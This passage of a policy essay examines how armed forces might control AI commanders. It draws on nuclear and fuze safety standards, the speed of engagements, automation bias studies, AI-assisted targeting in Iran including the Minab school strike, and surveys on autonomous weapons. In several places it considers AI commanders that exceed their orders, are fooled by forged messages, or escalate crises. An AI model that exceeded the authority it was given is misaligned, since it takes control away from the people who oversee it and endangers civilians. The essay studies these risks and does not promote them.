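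Human forces have shared faults too. Headquarters may send every battalion the same wrong map or train every pilot in the same bad habit. But because officers differ in experience and temperament, some will doubt an order that others accept. If an enemy's forged message fools one copy of an AI model, it may well fool the rest, since the copies differ mainly in the information they receive.

Armies could reduce the danger by running different models in different units. The June 2026 presidential order already directs agencies to buy AI from several vendors, though for other reasons. Using different models would help only to the extent that their faults differed, and rival models may have been trained on much of the same data. The units would also find it harder to work together.

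Under the simple rule, the shared fault doesn't strengthen the case for negative control, because the rule depends on average deaths, which are the same in both cases. Suppose a check on the whole force cut the daily chance of the shared fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent an average of 9.9 deaths a day. If the check also had a 1-in-100 daily chance of stopping the whole force when it needed to fight, it would save lives on balance only if M was below 990, the same limit as in the nuclear example. But M is now the number of deaths that follow when an entire force is paralyzed for a day, which could be much more than 990 in a major war.

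The case for a check is stronger if 10,000 deaths in one day are worse than ten deaths a day for 1,000 days. For a government they probably are, because allies might leave the war, the enemy might retaliate against cities, and the public might turn against the army. An army can also adjust to errors that happen steadily, but 10,000 people may die in a day before it can change anything. Leaders who think this way will care more about shared faults than they would if they considered only the average number of deaths. They will also want checks that can't fail all at once.

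### When a small attack starts a large war

The figure of ten deaths counts only the people whom a strike kills directly. An unauthorized attack can also start a war, as happened in Manchuria in September 1931. Japanese army officers there blew up a short stretch of railway near Mukden without approval from Tokyo and blamed the Chinese. The damage was so slight that a train soon passed over the spot, but the army used the explosion as a pretext to seize Manchuria, and the civilian government could not stop the army.

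Suppose an unauthorized strike kills ten people and also has a 1-in-100 chance of starting a war that kills 100,000. L is then 1,010, and the check in the earlier example is worth having as long as M is below about ten, rather than 0.1. If the chance of war is 1 in 10, that limit rises to about 99. Both limits are still below the nuclear one, but they would justify a good deal of caution.

Most mistaken attacks don't start wars. In July 1988 an American cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. No wider war followed, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq later that month. The Japanese officers at Mukden in 1931 wanted a war and kept pushing for one, but if an AI commander attacked by mistake, its government could disown the attack and switch the system off. The government would still have to persuade the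 other side that the attack was an error, and governments that attack on purpose may claim the same.

The chance of starting a war depends on where and when an AI commander operates, so L does too. This fits how presidents have controlled human officers, since political risk explained the presidents' decisions better than explosive power did.

A conventional attack could also hit nuclear forces. The same bombers may carry both conventional and nuclear missiles, and a radar that guides air defenses may also warn of a nuclear attack. An AI commander might destroy such a radar as a useful target without accounting for its nuclear role. The other side might think the attack was meant to disarm it and feel pressed to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. If it used them, L would be at least as large as it is for nuclear weapons, even though the first attack was conventional.

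In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some reason not to assume that every such attack would lead to nuclear war. But Russia knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and so could not have been preparing a nuclear first strike. It might have seen a similar attack by the United States as preparation for one.

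*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI create new routes to escalation, and cites simulations in which language models escalated crises. The concern is plausible, but frightened human officers also start fights, and the argument leaves open how likely escalation is under an AI commander with narrow orders.

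### What official safety standards allow

The United States at first matched its safety standards for nuclear weapons to the harm an accident was likely to do. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, describes an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum chance of 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs and 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful.

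*Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a staff study by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military body that looked after the weapons, took a similar approach. It drew on an Army analysis that converted fifty years of American disasters into equivalent nuclear explosions. Since the country had survived those disasters, the Army analysts inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate.

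The 1957 study proposed that each weapon should have less than a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding by accident over its lifetime, from any cause, including human error and sabotage. But it warned that extreme safety could make weapons less reliable, and it offered looser limits in case the goal led to a "militarily unusable" weapon. For weapons in storage, the limit stayed at 1 in 10 million for yields above one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and was 1 in 100,000 for smaller ones. For weapons ready for use, such as bombs already on an aircraft, the limits were 1 in 50,000 above ten kilotons and 1 in 10,000 below. The study therefore allowed more risk where an explosion would do less harm and where delay would do more, much as the simple rule suggests.

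It also counted escalation as part of the harm, because an enemy might attack during the confusion after an accident, or Americans might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, replaced this sliding scale with limits for every nuclear weapon. The chance that faulty components cause a nuclear explosion must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million in any one accident, such as a fire or plane crash. Weaver reports that essentially the same limits still applied in 2014.

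Direct harm alone doesn't easily explain a limit that ignores yield. The Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that American infantry had in the 1960s, had about the same explosive power as the GBU-43, the big conventional bomb that a general later used in Afghanistan on his own authority. Officials came to treat nuclear weapons as a separate class, perhaps because they thought any nuclear explosion, however small, could lead to nuclear war, or because the nuclear taboo influenced them.

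Conventional ammunition also has strict safety limits. A fuze is the part that sets off a shell or bomb, and a faulty one can kill the soldiers loading the ammunition. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing by an Army engineer, gives the limits in the American standard. Before launch, no more than 1 fuze in a million may arm or go off by accident. The limit for arming is 1 in 10,000 between firing and the shell leaving the gun, and 1 in 1,000 from then until the shell is a safe distance away.

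The nuclear limit is 1,000 times stricter than the strictest fuze limit, but an atomic bomb might kill 10,000 times as many people as a shell that kills ten. The fuze limit therefore allows fewer deaths per weapon on average. This comparison is rough, because the limits cover different periods and armies handle millions of shells but only thousands of nuclear weapons. Still, it shows that the armed forces require strict safeguards even on weapons that can't cause a catastrophe.

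A safe fuze takes money and design effort, but until launch it barely conflicts with the need for a shell to always work when used, because nobody wants one to explode before it has been fired. The safety limits begin to loosen at launch. A check on an AI commander, however, would have to work during the battle, when a delay can get people killed.

Fuze limits also mainly protect the side firing the shell. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier version of the standard, applies its failure rates only until the shell is a safe distance away or "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". An army that values its own soldiers' lives more than those of enemy civilians will use a lower L for errors that kill those civilians than the number of dead would suggest. It may insist on strong checks to keep an AI commander from firing on the army's own side but accept weaker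 checks against bombing the wrong village.

Fuze engineers are already wary of software. Redington explains that, under the Army safety board's guidance, analysts assign software a chance of failure close to 100%. This assumption spares them from analyzing all the ways a complicated program could go wrong, though they don't expect it to fail every time. They must then show that some simpler barrier, such as a mechanical part that moves only under the force of a real launch, would prevent an explosion even if the software failed. Janow's briefing adds that at least two safety features must be independent, so that one cause is unlikely to defeat both.

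All these numbers concern accidents, not unauthorized use. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), a manual on nuclear weapons safety, covers unauthorized use in a separate standard, which calls for measures to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon without an emergency war order or direction from competent authority. The standard gives no acceptable rate for such acts. Engineers can test how often a switch fails, but they can't put a crew through enough crises to measure how often it would mutiny.

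Even the limits for accidents were hard to check. By the late 1960s, Sandia's engineers had concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to support a meaningful estimate. When they burned circuit boards, parts behaved in ways nobody had expected. They changed the design so that safety depended more on simple physical principles, for example by surrounding the detonators with barriers that keep out stray electricity.

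Engineers can test an AI commander in millions of simulated battles, which they can't do with a crew. But those battles include only situations that a person thought of or a program generated, and a real war will include others. Arms inspectors can check a missile with physical measurements, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable way to detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it occurs. A government could write a limit of 1 in a million into its rules for AI commanders, but its engineers could not yet show that a system met it.

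## Speed of battle and lost communications

A government might deploy an AI commander it could not show was safe if it thought human officers were too slow to win. Time pressure has loosened control before, as when Eisenhower let air defense commanders fire nuclear weapons without asking him. But military decisions vary widely in how quickly they must be made, and a good reason to automate the fastest ones may not apply to the rest.

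### Three clocks

The *engagement clock* runs in seconds and covers a single exchange of fire, such as a ship shooting at an incoming missile. The *targeting clock* runs in minutes to hours, while a staff finds a target, checks what it is and picks a weapon. The *command clock* runs in hours to days and covers decisions about which units go where, what they should achieve and when they should stop.

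Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometers away. The missile flies just above the waves, so the curve of the earth hid it until then. At Mach 2, or about 680 meters per second, it will arrive in about 44 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's missiles average 1,000 meters per second and must hit the attacker at least five kilometers away. The attacker reaches that point after about 37 seconds and the defending missile needs five seconds to get there, so the crew must fire within 32 seconds. To have five seconds to see whether the first shot missed and still fire a second, they must fire the first within about 15 seconds. In that time they can do very little to check whether the radar is right.

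Suppose 100 slow drones approach a base over ten minutes, and an officer needs 30 seconds to check and approve each shot. One officer could approve only 20 shots in that time, so 80 drones would get through. Five officers could approve all 100 shots. The 80 missed drones would result from a shortage of officers, so they wouldn't show that people are too slow or that the base needs a machine.

The minimum of five officers assumes that the drones arrive at a steady rate. If all 100 come within two minutes, the base needs 25 officers, plus some way to keep two of them from shooting at the same drone. A small ship has no room for 25 approvers, so the number of drones can still be a good practical reason to automate. But a commander can handle large numbers in other ways, such as letting one officer approve fire at a whole group of drones flying together. Only earlier warning or automation would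 help with the missile, because ten officers cannot check one radar track in a tenth of the time one officer takes.

### How much speed an AI commander would add

An AI commander would work mostly on the timescale of command, where much of the time goes into moving forces. If a staff takes six hours to plan an attack and the brigade then needs three hours to drive into position, an AI commander that planned it in six minutes would cut the total from 9 hours to 3.1. This is a large advantage, since the attack would begin before an enemy with a human staff had finished planning its response.

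But if a general took ten minutes to read the plan and approve it, the total would still be under 3.3 hours. Nearly all of the gain comes from faster planning, which an army can have without giving up human command. Ten minutes is not long to review a plan for a brigade, though.

AI command on both sides could speed up command decisions. Tanks would still have to drive and ships to refuel, but drones and missiles already in range need little time to move. A drone 20 kilometers from its target, flying at 120 kilometers an hour, arrives in ten minutes, so a ten-minute review by a general doubles the time between the plan and the attack. If the enemy's AI also moved its units every few minutes, the plan might be out of date before the general had finished reading it. Each side would then have a reason to drop the review, especially if it expected the other side to do the same.

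Lacey expects roughly this future, and it is possible, but only if both armies have plenty of weapons in range and enough ammunition to keep using them. It would also be dangerous in a crisis. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that an AI weapon patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. With AI commanders on both sides, the two armies could exchange fire several times before either government heard about the first shot. Governments therefore have a reason to keep command decisions slow during a standoff, even if their generals would like them to be faster once a war has begun.

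### Automatic defenses and the human veto

For decades, navies and armies have let machines fire at the speed combat requires. Aegis, the US Navy's main air defense system, connects a ship's radars, computers and missiles. The crew can make every firing decision themselves or let the computer fire at anything that meets conditions they have entered, such as high speed, low altitude and a course toward the ship. Even in the most automatic setting, sailors can stop it from firing.

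Armed forces evidently do not insist that a person approve each shot when the alternative is being hit. The Army's Patriot air defense system has one mode in which an operator must order each shot and another in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defenses of this kind from its senior review. Captains who set Aegis to automatic are in effect pre-delegating the decision to fire to a machine, though only briefly and only against incoming objects.

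A person on the loop has a veto, and the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003 are the best-known evidence of how it can fail. The British inquiry into the downing of a Tornado jet found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

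According to later accounts of the Navy F-18's loss, another crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and switched its launchers from standby to ready. The track was false, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without an order. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute both accidents, which killed three people, partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Tornado's crew died because the people who could veto the shot saw only what the system showed them, whereas the operators in the F-18 case do not seem to have known there was a shot to veto.

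When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had more accurate information than the crew acted on. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. The Navy's inquiry gave a slightly different account, in which the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors reported that it was descending and using a military one. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an air attack. They fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, so they had far more than 44 seconds.

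An automatic Aegis might not have fired on a climbing plane, while an automatic Patriot would have shot down the Tornado, as its crew did. The record therefore doesn't support a general rule for or against having people make the final decision to fire in the short time an engagement allows. It suggests that a human veto is of little use unless the person has a source of information other than the machine, and time to use it.

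### An experiment with cadets

*Automation bias* means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for both. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

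Participants had to say whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the plane was often hidden. After a participant answered, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

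In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages apparently include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate for both.

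Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they report is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who already had the right answer.

The study gives some reason to think officers can learn to use a veto well, though it can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers who faced no danger, and they made one kind of decision a few times over about 12 minutes. An officer who approves targets for 12 hours might do worse. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults, which supplied the public sample, found that people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew almost nothing or a good deal.

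Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. If so, better AI will make mistakes less often, but officers will be less likely to catch them. The researchers add that an army could produce the same result through procedures that required staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

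The American campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, relied heavily on AI to speed up targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The United States alone had hit 5,500 by March 11, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (Washington Post, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

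American staffs used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Before and during the campaign, the system, which included Anthropic's Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It could also propose which unit should attack and with what weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to the Washington Post, a three-star officer usually approves a target, or someone more senior if it is sensitive.

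This pace is hard for people to keep up with mostly because of the volume of targets. If an analyst needed half an hour to recheck each of the first day's 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, so about 21 analysts would have to be on duty at all times that day. If a proper check took ten hours per target, the command would need about 420 on duty, but planners knew many of the targets well before the war and could have spread the work over weeks.

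Kahn and colleagues note that before 2026, 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon could have assigned some of the people this freed to checking.

It is also unclear how much the speed achieved. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. An AI system can fill a target list in minutes, but that does not settle whether destroying the targets will win the war, a question that falls under the command clock.

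### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 182. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so the account below relies largely on unnamed officials.

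The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and Iran had walled it off from the base by 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed Central Command data that still labeled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note got lost because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report. Senior commanders also bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quotes sources who say the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

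Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people had made the error. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided it, because comparing satellite images or doing a simple web search would have revealed the school. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had used the outdated label and recommended the site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation and notes that it did not find that software ordered or carried out the attack.

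These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, Maven passed the error along, and people approved it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified a failure it did not necessarily create. It is hard to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. In 1999, long before such software, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had marked the wrong building and their databases did not show where the embassy was. Albergotti reasonably hopes that AI will catch such errors, but there is little sign of this so far. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

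As far as anyone has shown, the Minab strike was authorized, because the site was on an approved target list. A coded lock would not have prevented it, since the people with the authority to attack had decided to. But the strike is strong evidence about time pressure, because the hurry came from the pace commanders had set for themselves. The wall around the school had stood for about a decade, and the United States chose the day the war began, so nobody had to decide in 44 seconds.

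The case also shows how a military can keep people in command while giving them less to do. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force. Cohen reports that by early July, leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command later tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, though this is thin evidence. If this is right, the command responded to a deadly error partly by using more AI, with people still approving decisions.

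Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Militaries could therefore keep humans formally in command, as predicted, while their approvals give them less and less control.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Nuclear locks rest on the assumption that a weapon should do nothing if its link to higher authority fails. In Ukraine, both armies try every day to break each other's links. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, and jammers can cut the signal, often in the last seconds, when the drone is low and close to its target.

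One remedy is a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. It keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Another is software that keeps tracking a target the pilot has already chosen and finishes the attack after the link is lost. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Russia has widely used the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly includes AI that can pick targets without a person.

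If an army copied the nuclear rule, its enemy could stop attacks by jamming communications. If jamming cut the link to 60 of every 100 drones and each of those had to abort, the chance of blocking a needed act would be 6 in 10, compared with 1 in 100 in the earlier example of a check on unauthorized use. Nuclear forces seldom need to fire, and an enemy that cut their communications would be taking an enormous risk, whereas jamming drones is routine.

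Lost communications are therefore a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack that a person started, but a weaker reason to let it choose a new target, partly because the software may choose badly. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, but camouflage has presumably improved too.

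An AI commander at headquarters would lose contact with jammed drones just as a general would, so jamming is a reason to put software in the weapons rather than in command of them. An AI commander near the front could keep directing its units after losing contact with headquarters, but so could a captain who knew the division's objective. The case for an AI commander is strongest where no human officer is present, as in a group of unmanned submarines, which radio can barely reach underwater.

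Orders can go out of date while a force is out of contact. If a drone loses its link ten seconds before impact, little can have changed by the time it strikes. But a group of submarines out of contact for a week might sink a ship six days after a ceasefire. Human soldiers have also followed outdated orders. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, did not accept that the Second World War had ended. He and his men went on raiding and killing islanders, and Onoda stopped only in 1974, when his old commander flew in to relieve him of his orders.

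## The nuclear taboo and norms on autonomous weapons

The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo, the belief that using such weapons at all is wrong, may be part of the reason they held back. Few people feel that way about conventional bombs. If the taboo is what makes armed forces guard so carefully against unauthorized nuclear use, they have less reason to worry about an AI commander that exceeds its orders with conventional weapons. A norm against letting machines kill might take the taboo's place, but it would have to be strong and cover machines that command as well as those that shoot.

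### The taboo and the rule against unauthorized use

The nuclear taboo is a norm against anyone using nuclear weapons, while the rule against unauthorized use limits who may decide to use them. A president who orders a nuclear first strike through the proper channels violates the taboo but not the rule. A colonel who fires a nuclear shell at an invading army without permission violates the rule, even if the colonel's country regards nuclear shells as ordinary artillery.

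In the United States, tight control over nuclear weapons seems to have taken hold before the taboo on using them. Congress put the bombs in civilian hands in 1946, when most Americans still approved of the attack on Hiroshima, and Truman kept them there in 1948. Years later, senior officials still expected nuclear weapons to become normal. According to Tannenwald, Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that their use "would become accepted throughout the world" as soon as people could get hold of them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought battlefield nuclear weapons would inevitably come to be seen as conventional. Yet their administration gave only a few commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

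The two norms developed partly over the same period. Tannenwald finds leaders already calling nuclear use a taboo in the early 1950s, and Truman's remark in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" seems to express an early form of the same feeling. Many of the costly safeguards, including the coded locks, came in the 1960s or later, as the taboo was growing stronger. Even if the taboo did not give governments the idea of control, it may have made them willing to pay more for it.

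Eisenhower's pre-delegation of nuclear authority fits this reading. He delegated most freely for air defense, where nuclear use seemed least objectionable, but he still prohibited anyone from exceeding the authority he gave them.

Armies banned the unauthorized use of force long before they had nuclear weapons, and General Lavelle lost his command for unauthorized strikes with conventional bombs. An armed force therefore does not need a taboo on conventional weapons to object when an AI commander exceeds its orders. But without that taboo, it may be less willing to become slower or weaker to prevent such violations.

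### How the nuclear taboo formed

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It consists of beliefs about nuclear use, so it is separate from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. It covers every nuclear weapon, including those small enough for a battlefield. The law is less clear, because the World Court found in 1996 that nuclear use would generally be unlawful but could not decide whether that held in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake.

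Tannenwald argues that the United States resisted the nuclear taboo for years, because a taboo would deny the country the right to rely on nuclear weapons for its security. American diplomats repeatedly voted against United Nations resolutions that declared nuclear use illegal. Pressure for the taboo came largely from a worldwide protest movement, states without nuclear weapons and the UN. The stalemate between the superpowers also helped, but only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form.

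Two moral views competed during those years. In the traditional military view, a weapon is neither good nor bad in itself, and what matters is how people use it. The other view, which eventually won, was that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong. Its supporters had to draw a line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as engineers built smaller nuclear weapons.

Governments that oppose a ban on autonomous weapons usually take the traditional view that an army can use any weapon lawfully or unlawfully, including a drone that picks its own targets. American officials argued much the same about nuclear weapons in the 1950s and lost, so a taboo on AI command could still develop, even though none exists today. But opponents of nuclear weapons had an advantage that opponents of autonomous weapons lack, since each year without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify.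 Armies already use weapons with some autonomy, and every year of use makes them seem more normal.

### Surveys that challenge the taboo

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly Americans hold the taboo in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They described a terrorist laboratory building a nuclear weapon and asked whether the United States should destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had the same chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, about half preferred the nuclear one. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and mostly judges it by military usefulness.

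In a harsher test published in 2017, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran that the United States could end either by destroying a city or by invading and losing many soldiers. A majority of respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that norms against killing civilians influence American opinion more than this result suggests.

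A defender of the taboo can also point out that survey respondents don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about governments, including how leaders talk, the agreements they sign and the military plans they give up. A president may feel bound by a taboo that half the public would set aside. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a norm on autonomous weapons will hold by itself. If Americans will set aside the best-established norm about weapons for a better chance of hitting the target, they may well do the same with a newer one.

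The experiments covered only strikes the government had ordered. Voters who would accept such a strike might still object to letting an officer order one. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, suggested giving NATO commanders more authority over battlefield nuclear weapons, Lyndon Johnson's campaign effectively used the suggestion against him. Goldwater lost badly, though for many reasons.

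### What the public thinks of military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey on military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Nearly all of this period was before the strike on the Minab school. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table gives the average rating in each country.

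| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt communications | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units with no human involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
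| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

Respondents in every country surveyed liked the fully autonomous system least, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. They had reservations about machines that kill on their own, but on average they did not treat the idea as unthinkable.

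The same people sounded much stricter when asked whether they agreed with the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany, and was 6.05 in the United States. Anyone who meant "never" literally should have given the autonomous system a 1 or a 2, but Americans gave it 4.31 on average.

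Some of this gap may come from who answered. In the United States, 928 people gave an opinion on the principle, but only 779 rated the autonomous system. Across the survey, people with stronger objections in principle were more likely to say they could not judge any of the six uses. The question also described a defense system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which is about the most acceptable form of autonomous killing. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would matter more for an offensive weapon.

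Even so, the pattern resembles the one in *Atomic Aversion*, where a general reluctance gave way in a particular case. *Morally Opposed?* (2026), by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, may help explain it. As Jungherr and colleagues summarize it, some people oppose autonomous weapons because they think it morally wrong to remove humans from decisions about life and death. Others oppose them because of the consequences they expect, so their opposition depends on how well the weapons work. Better software could win over the second group but should not affect the first.

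The nine-country survey measured only principled opposition, which had a modest influence on ratings. With other attitudes held constant, Jungherr and colleagues found that people one standard deviation above average in principled opposition rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, while those one standard deviation above average in their belief that AI benefits society rated it 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses, principled opposition made almost no difference. Support for autonomous weapons could grow with general enthusiasm for AI, even if people's views about killing don't change.

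Fear of AI may not stop its military use. In a survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of using it militarily. They may have expected other countries to build it anyway, but the survey cannot establish the reason.

None of the six uses respondents were asked about was an AI commander. The AI that suggests attacks during combat is closest to an adviser, and the autonomous defense system is a weapon. An AI commander combines lethal force with little human involvement, so people might like it even less than the defense system. But if human crews still fired the weapons, some respondents might not think of the AI commander as a machine that kills. These answers don't show which reaction would be more common.

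### What senior officers trust

Officers would have more influence than the public over whether an armed force accepts AI command. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) explains that each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. To estimate how much different features changed officers' trust, Lushenko randomly varied nine of them, including how precise the technology was, how many civilians died and how much control people kept.

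On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was even lower when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But officers trusted a manually operated system less than one with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human involvement as possible.

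Civilian deaths affected officers' trust far more than autonomy did. Trust fell by 0.31 from the fewest civilian deaths to the most, and by 0.09 from shared control to full autonomy. Raising precision from moderate to the highest level increased trust by 0.11. If these effects simply add up, officers would trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control, which looks much more like conditional opposition than a taboo.

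Officers also trusted AI about 0.09 more when international rules governed its use than when no rules did. This is some evidence that a treaty could make officers more comfortable with military AI, an effect most treaty campaigners do not intend.

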